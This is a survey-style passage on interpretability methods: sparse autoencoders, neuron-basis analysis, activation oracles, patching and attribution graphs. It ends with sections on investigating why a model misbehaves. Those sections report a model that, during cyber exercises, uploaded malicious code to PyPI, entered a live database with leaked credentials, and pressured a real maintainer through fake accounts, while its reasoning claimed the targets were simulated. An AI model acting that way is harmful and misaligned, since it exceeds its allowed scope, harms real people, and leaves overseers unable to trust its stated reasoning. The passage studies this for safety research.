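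*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, applies a similar control to the SAE itself. In some SAEs, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the other parameters. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when their features were used as probes. The team also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 9% of the features, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that make them up.

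Other methods that need no labels may do better than SAEs. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes one that looks for small groups of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, the features it found steered the models more effectively than both SAE features and difference-of-means directions, even though the latter use labels. Some groups of neurons recurred across features with related meanings.

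### The dispute over neurons

If groups of neurons are good units, single neurons might be too. A language model's neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each position separately. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The activation is close to zero when the gate is nearly closed, but it can be positive or negative when the gate is open. The two signs, or poles, have opposite effects on the running total, so researchers describe them separately. They do this much as they label SAE features, but without training a second network or introducing reconstruction error.

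Early attempts were discouraging. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study in which Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

Part of the problem may have been where researchers measured the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the MLP's output, in which the layer has already mixed its neurons together. They measured the neurons before this mixing. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word could be "does" or "do". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones,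 and held everything else at its average value. Measuring before the mixing cut the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference between the two verbs almost perfectly, matching the SAE features.

This removes one reason for preferring SAEs, at least on four simple sentence patterns. It doesn't show that people can understand the 200 neurons, because every neuron in a small set could still be uninterpretable.

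Cammarata makes that further claim in an essay that first disputes the old evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons for later layers to retrieve. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron that responded to both cats and cars detects a V shape that they share.

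Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, but each step made sense. He also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small models should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with a single car neuron in place of several specialised ones.

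From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The percentages are also for poles rather than whole neurons, so a neuron with unrelated positive and negative jobs counts as two poles with one job each. If the poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have a single main job at each pole.

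Goodfire followed the essay in November with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the parts of the network that caused them and the parts that used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

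Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the team replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The team could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

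The last two results are more impressive than the first. Random text is rarely related to the Titanic, so a vague description such as "ships" would also do well at distinguishing it from passages about the Titanic. A better test would be to distinguish passages about the Titanic from passages about other shipwrecks.

The team describes the 2.9% rise in loss as modest. Under the scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), training the model with a little over half the computation would raise its loss by roughly as much. This conversion is crude for a model built in 2026, but it suggests that the weak activations together contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

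The sparsity result also came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23, keeping the 2.9% limit and measuring how many neurons each model needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have so many more neurons. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, single-MLP models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. The group also notes that the Goodfire test left alone a shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons count, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. This is a first post by a little-known group, which has yet to publish its own test of the 90% estimate. Even so, anyone who hopes to explain a large model's answer neuron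 by neuron has to deal with the number of neurons, however small the percentage.

Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared them with ordinary models using probes that could draw on only a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less likely than those in ordinary models to mix unrelated meanings, and the gap widened as the router became more selective. Some of this may come from the sorting of tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for mixture-of-experts and ordinary models.

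*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that it matters which texts Goodfire used, because researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in untested situations. It suggests testing the method on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that has one function in ordinary text might well behave differently in these cases.

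The strongest independent support comes from two researchers at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of what activates it does not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so reading single neurons would show only part of how the model recalls that fact.

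In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Much the same result counted against SAEs, although neurons, unlike SAEs, need no additional training.

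Several researchers are unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make any of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

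Hilton's very low estimate of how much people understand about the best models is compatible with the 90% estimate, because naming what a neuron responds to is a small part of explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Goodfire has a commercial interest in its findings, but Shone and Dunlap, and Arora and colleagues, reached compatible findings elsewhere. Given these findings, a researcher can now reasonably look at the neurons first and train an SAE only if the neurons are unreadable.

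### Descriptions in words

Labelling neurons or features one by one can still leave a researcher with thousands of labels for a single sentence. A newer approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations directly. The best-known version is *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (December 2025). The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers record activations from the original model, insert them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, and add a question in plain English, such as whether the model is hiding something. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the original model had received or which words surrounded the recorded position.

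Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on four tasks of uncovering hidden information. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. On all four tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three they did best of all the methods. They also identified facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, although they had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

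An oracle takes far more computation than a probe to train and to question, but the researcher can ask it about anything without first collecting labels. It is hard to know where an oracle's answer came from. Activations contain a good deal of information about the input text, so an oracle may work out what the text was and then answer from its own general knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) reports evidence of this in earlier systems of the same type. On several standard tests, a language model given only the input text did as well as one given the activations. The secret-word task is a better test because the word never appears in the text.

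Later designs are meant to tie the description more closely to the activations. Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) first reduces the activations to a short list of concepts. A second part of the system then answers using only that list, so a person can check what the answer relied on. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) work like an SAE with a paragraph of text in the middle. One model describes the activations, another reconstructs them from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. A description can still contain invented details, because training doesn't penalize a false detail as long as the rest is enough to reconstruct the activations.

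All these systems produce fluent answers whether or not the activations contain the information. An easy check is to ask the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activations.

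## Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A probe might show that a model represents Texas while answering a question about Dallas, but researchers usually need an intervention to show that the model uses Texas to get the answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. Interventions differ in what they change, what they change it to, and how researchers measure the effect.

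### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes part of a network by overwriting its activation with a fixed value. Before its training step, the car neuron had weights of 0.8 for wheels and 0.5 for windows and a constant of −1, and its activation for the photograph of a car was 1.1. Setting the window activation to zero lowers this to 0.6. Setting it to 0.5, its average over the car and the bicycle, lowers the car neuron's activation to 0.85. Researchers often prefer the average, because a neuron in a real model may rarely be at zero, and an unusual value can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to what they are testing.

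Ablation can make a part look less important than it is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which later parts of a language model partly made up for ablated attention heads, by amounts that varied between inputs. Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song.

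Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input instead of a fixed value. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt (the clean run) and saves the activations of one part of the model. They then run the model on the second prompt (the corrupted run), but replace that part's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the part probably helps determine the city.

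A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A common measure of the answer is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patching score is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the measure is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half the effect.

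The score depends on the measure. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, these logit differences give "Paris" a probability of 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 73% after patching. With these probabilities, the same formula gives a score of 0.71. A researcher who counted only the model's top answer would report complete success, because patching changed that answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

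Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring back "Paris". Copying the corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the original. If two parts of the model both carry the city, restoring either one may be enough to bring back "Paris", so the model may still give that answer when only one of them is corrupted.

### Gradients and circuits

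Patching every part separately takes one run per part, and a large model has millions of neurons. Attribution can estimate all these effects together. For each activation, the researcher multiplies the difference in its value between the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

The estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a photograph of a building produces a window activation of 1 and no wheel activation. The car neuron's total is −0.5, so its activation is zero and would stay at zero if the wheel activation rose slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution estimates that wheels have no effect. But patching in the wheel activation of 2 from the photograph of the car raises the neuron's activation to 1.1. A method called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two wheel activations. With enough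 points, it gives the correct value of 1.1 here.

Arora and colleagues used ten points in their study of subject-verb agreement, so they had to compute gradients through the whole model ten times. RelP, which worked better for them, computes gradients only once. It holds some quantities, such as the model's attention to each word, fixed at their values for the current prompt. This leaves a simpler calculation whose gradients are less erratic.

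The parts with the highest attribution form a candidate circuit for the behaviour. Researchers test it in two ways, both with a formula like the patching score. To measure faithfulness, they keep the circuit, overwrite everything else with averages and calculate what fraction of the behaviour survives, which should be close to 1. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit and keep everything else, so the surviving fraction should be close to 0. A circuit that includes only one of a network's two copies of a mechanism can have a faithfulness of 1, but it fails the completeness test, also with a score of 1, because the other copy still produces the behaviour.

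Benchmarks compare circuit-finding methods by testing them on the same tasks. Arora and colleagues used one for subject-verb agreement that provides 300 pairs of openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", for finding a circuit and 40 new pairs for testing it. The broader Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, covers several models and tasks. When Arora and colleagues tested attribution methods on it, RelP performed best. These benchmarks give high scores to small circuits that reproduce a behaviour. For most tasks nobody knows the true circuit, so a good score is weak evidence that anyone has correctly described what the circuit's parts do.

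### A network that researchers explained in full

A small network that learned modular addition is still one of the most completely explained. Its task was to add two numbers below 113 and, if the total was 113 or more, subtract 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm it used in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

The network added numbers by treating them as angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represented each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combined these to get the sine and cosine of the total. It then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total's. On the ordinary clock, 2 o'clock scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock each score 0.87. The network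 added up the scores from five clocks that ran at different speeds, which widened this difference. With just two clocks, one moving 30 degrees per hour and the other 150, the right answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.

Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and the activations, then confirmed it by ablation. Removing the five speeds ruined the network's answers, while removing the other speeds did no harm. They could also check their account on every possible input, since the network's only inputs were 12,769 pairs of numbers.

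Ordinary addition in a language model is messier. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the total, another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and later features combine the results into 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The team also mislabelled some features at first. For example, they thought a feature that detects 6 + 9 detected any total ending in 5. They could correct such mistakes by plotting each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most of what a language model does has no such complete list of cases to check.

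### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues developed a way to trace many steps of an answer at once. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It uses a few active features to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs. Each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

The transcoder is only a rough substitute for a model's MLPs. When it replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% probability.

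To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as "error nodes" and hold the model's attention fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows. There can be millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph, typically removing about nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

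*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state and then its capital, or simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The two branches meet at features that promote the word "Austin".

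The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested the graph by intervening in the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

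The best evidence came from swapping one state for another. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppression can stop a model from giving an answer for many reasons, but it is hard to see why this swap would produce "Sacramento" unless the model were using the state to find the capital.

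The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two steps. Arora and colleagues found similar intermediate steps in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons, and could change the answer by steering them. The "Texas" step is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the transcoder.

These tests have two limitations. Ameisen and colleagues report that they typically tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. The way the intervention works also guaranteed that some effects on intermediate features would match the graph. The change in the model's final answer is better evidence, as the team points out.

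In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one well-known example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ends with that word. The couplet is good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but doesn't show that it usually does. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

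Error nodes are one reason for the failures. In one graph, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt through features. The rest started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The problem is worse for unusual text. When the team gave Claude a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. So the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful, although a safety team would most want an explanation for prompts like this.

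Holding attention fixed leaves other gaps in the graphs. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" back to the text after that letter but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method for extending the graphs to explain attention.

Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Predictions became much worse many layers after an intervention. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still need to test each important step separately.

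### When a successful patch misleads

A patch can change the answer exactly as predicted even though the model never uses what the researcher changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, its three neurons have activations (x, 0, x) and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but its activation is always zero, so only the third passes the input on.

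Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5 and on 1, which gives activations of (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). They then patch from the first run into the second along a direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The patch raises the sum of those two activations from 1 to 5, splitting the increase evenly between them. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, but this is because the difference in the first neuron has been used to activate the second, a normally dormant pathway.

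Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little to this. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find a direction in that MLP, and patching along it nevertheless reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the preference 8% stronger.

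Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third neuron of the copying network, which really does pass on the input, fails the same removal test, because after the removal the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if the answer stays the same, since several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer.

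Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test can reject a genuine direction, but the result for the whole MLP is harder to dismiss. If the MLP passed on the relevant information, swapping all its activations should have weakened the preference, unless two of its effects cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they still found a misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

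They recommend patching the running total that every layer adds its output to, because information from earlier layers can't bypass it. Patching a direction they found there reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 141%, so on average it preferred the wrong one. The reduction was still 128% after a similar removal test and 124% when they patched the whole total.

### Several explanations that fit

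Even without dormant pathways, several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. For example, a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check for "either but not both", or for "only the first or only the second". Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on this task and tried every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations. They also took two candidate algorithms, looked for places where the network might carry them out, and found 159 matches that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm. In a larger set of experiments, the median number of circuit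 interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

The problem is probably smaller in language models than these numbers suggest. A task with two inputs has only four cases, which leaves few observations that could rule out an explanation, and a network trained on one small task has spare capacity. Training the networks on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But a language model has far more parts to combine. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

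A researcher who only wants to predict the output on familiar inputs can use any of these explanations. The choice matters when the researcher relies on an explanation for new inputs, where the explanations may disagree, or uses it to decide which neurons to monitor. Preferring the smallest circuit helps a little, but in these experiments it did not narrow the options to one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper recommends testing methods on random networks, as Heap and colleagues did with SAEs, and reporting how much the explanation varies with the data and the settings. These checks would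 catch some false findings, but testing on random networks can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network. If both fit because the network has redundant pathways, researchers need more targeted interventions, such as changing two pathways together as well as separately.

### Five principles of inference

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism. They add that every step depends on the choice of measurement, as the different patching scores for Paris and Rome illustrate. The Dallas case meets the principles fairly well:

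1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues used transcoder features, and the "Texas" step also appeared when Arora and colleagues used neurons.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information the model uses. The swap with California showed that the state affects the answer.
3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Suppressing the Texas features might change the answer even if they only supported geography in general. The change to "Sacramento" is evidence that they identify the state.
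4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation. The suppression tests support two branches that meet, although the shortcut from Dallas to Austin complicates this picture.
5. Look for what stays the same under different conditions, and reconsider the unit of explanation if necessary. The intermediate step occurs in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, even though the individual features and neurons differ.

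Hu and colleagues support these principles with examples from neuroscience and AI, but they don't test whether researchers who follow them reach better conclusions. The principles also don't directly address how prompts are selected. A team could follow all five on its clearest example and still learn little about typical ones. For the Dallas case, a researcher could draw 100 cities at random, write down the capital each swap should produce, and report how many predictions were correct, counting every unreadable graph as a failure.

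## Finding out why a model misbehaves

Someone investigating misbehaviour has to start from what the model did, which may be a transcript with thousands of actions, and work backwards to a cause. A researcher tracing an answer about Dallas, by contrast, can choose the prompt and knows what the model should say.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces one such case back to the training data. The company had been testing its models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model registered the name and uploaded malicious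 code. Fifteen outside machines, probably security companies' scanners, installed the package. One leaked credentials that the model used to enter a company's live database.

The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Based on that, Anthropic reported in July that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

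### Reproducing the behaviour and forming hypotheses

The behavior in a single transcript may be rare, so investigators cut the transcript at some point, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it does the same thing. A second model simulates the results of the first model's commands, so nothing the first model does reaches a real system. When Anthropic replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays.

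Replays can also show that a model's good behaviour in a transcript is unusual for it. In another of the incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the next ten actions from the same point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time, so someone who read only the original transcript would overestimate how often the model backs off once it recognises a real victim.

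A replay starts with the model's earlier bad behaviour in its context, which may encourage more, so Anthropic also built new simulated exercises that started without any. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and any model that concluded the exercise was a simulation was correct.

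The transcript suggested several explanations. Mythos 5 might honestly have mistaken the internet for a simulation, or it might have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its choices also might not have depended on whether the systems were real. Five times, it responded to a sign that they were real by noting that its next step would work either way, though it was never considering a harmful action at the time.

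To test whether the model had made an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each command result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, that conclusion had appeared clearly in the model's reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap is reasonable, since the original model knew that it was in an exercise and the copies didn't. But as evidence accumulated, a fair reader would have become less sure that the system was simulated, while Mythos 5 became more sure. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it chose its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

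The model's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time in general and 27% of the time when told that its reply would stay private. Asking a model about its behaviour is useful, but its answers need checking as much as its written reasoning does.

### Reading the activations

Any uncertainty that the model did not write down might show in its activations. Anthropic looked for it using its natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. A high score for "perhaps" suggests uncertainty even if the model never writes the word.

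The transcript contained 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation. For 44 of them, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text did not. The template lens also detected uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but thinks they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

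Even that may overstate the evidence. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, and the autoencoder described a "real" checkout page that had just loaded. "Real" might only mean that the page worked. A good control would be to run the autoencoder on a model that really is in a simulation and see how often the same descriptions appear.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the models' answers to its questions. The autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these phrases may only summarise the text.

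For the internal research model, Anthropic did have a comparison. When asked whether it would go on if it knew its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but it carried on with the task in 210 of those 225. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal, while Anthropic found none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But this second group may have been small, since only 15 of the 225 answers to this question are left after removing the 210. If the signal were equally common in both groups, a group of 15 would have none about half the time.

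### Editing the transcript

The most informative experiments changed what the model had read. Anthropic edited the command results just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, hardly a change from before. An honest belief that the target was fake therefore can't be the whole explanation, because correcting that belief should have made the model more cautious.

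A more explicit edit did work. When a command result included a statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of replays with this edit, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

Anthropic also inserted a message reminding the model to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. The company calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to how the model interpreted new evidence.

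All of these edits changed text, so they don't show whether the doubts that the autoencoder described affected the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by strengthening the corresponding direction in the activations and checking whether the model stops more often. Until someone does that, the activation readings, like a probe's results, may reflect information the model doesn't use. In this investigation, the replays explained much more of the behaviour than the activation readings, which only hinted at unspoken doubt.

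### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic used language models to search records of its reinforcement learning for the source of the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, and its excuse was that it was in a sandbox. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable.

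This looks like a plausible source, but the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training probably wasn't rewarding it directly. The environments really were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is uncertain.

Anthropic then took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward only giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the halfway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the new version scored 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

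The experiment identifies a treatment for the misbehavior, but the original cause could be something else. Anthropic found no single root cause and does not fully understand why Mythos 5 was worse than its other models. The evidence came from classifying text and retraining, and it does not explain the mechanism inside the network.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the misbehaviour in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. This time the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer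 into accepting the code.

In a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated results, or asked it about the situation. With about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every replay, even with 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

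Järviniemi and colleagues found that five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where the models said attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap depended on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

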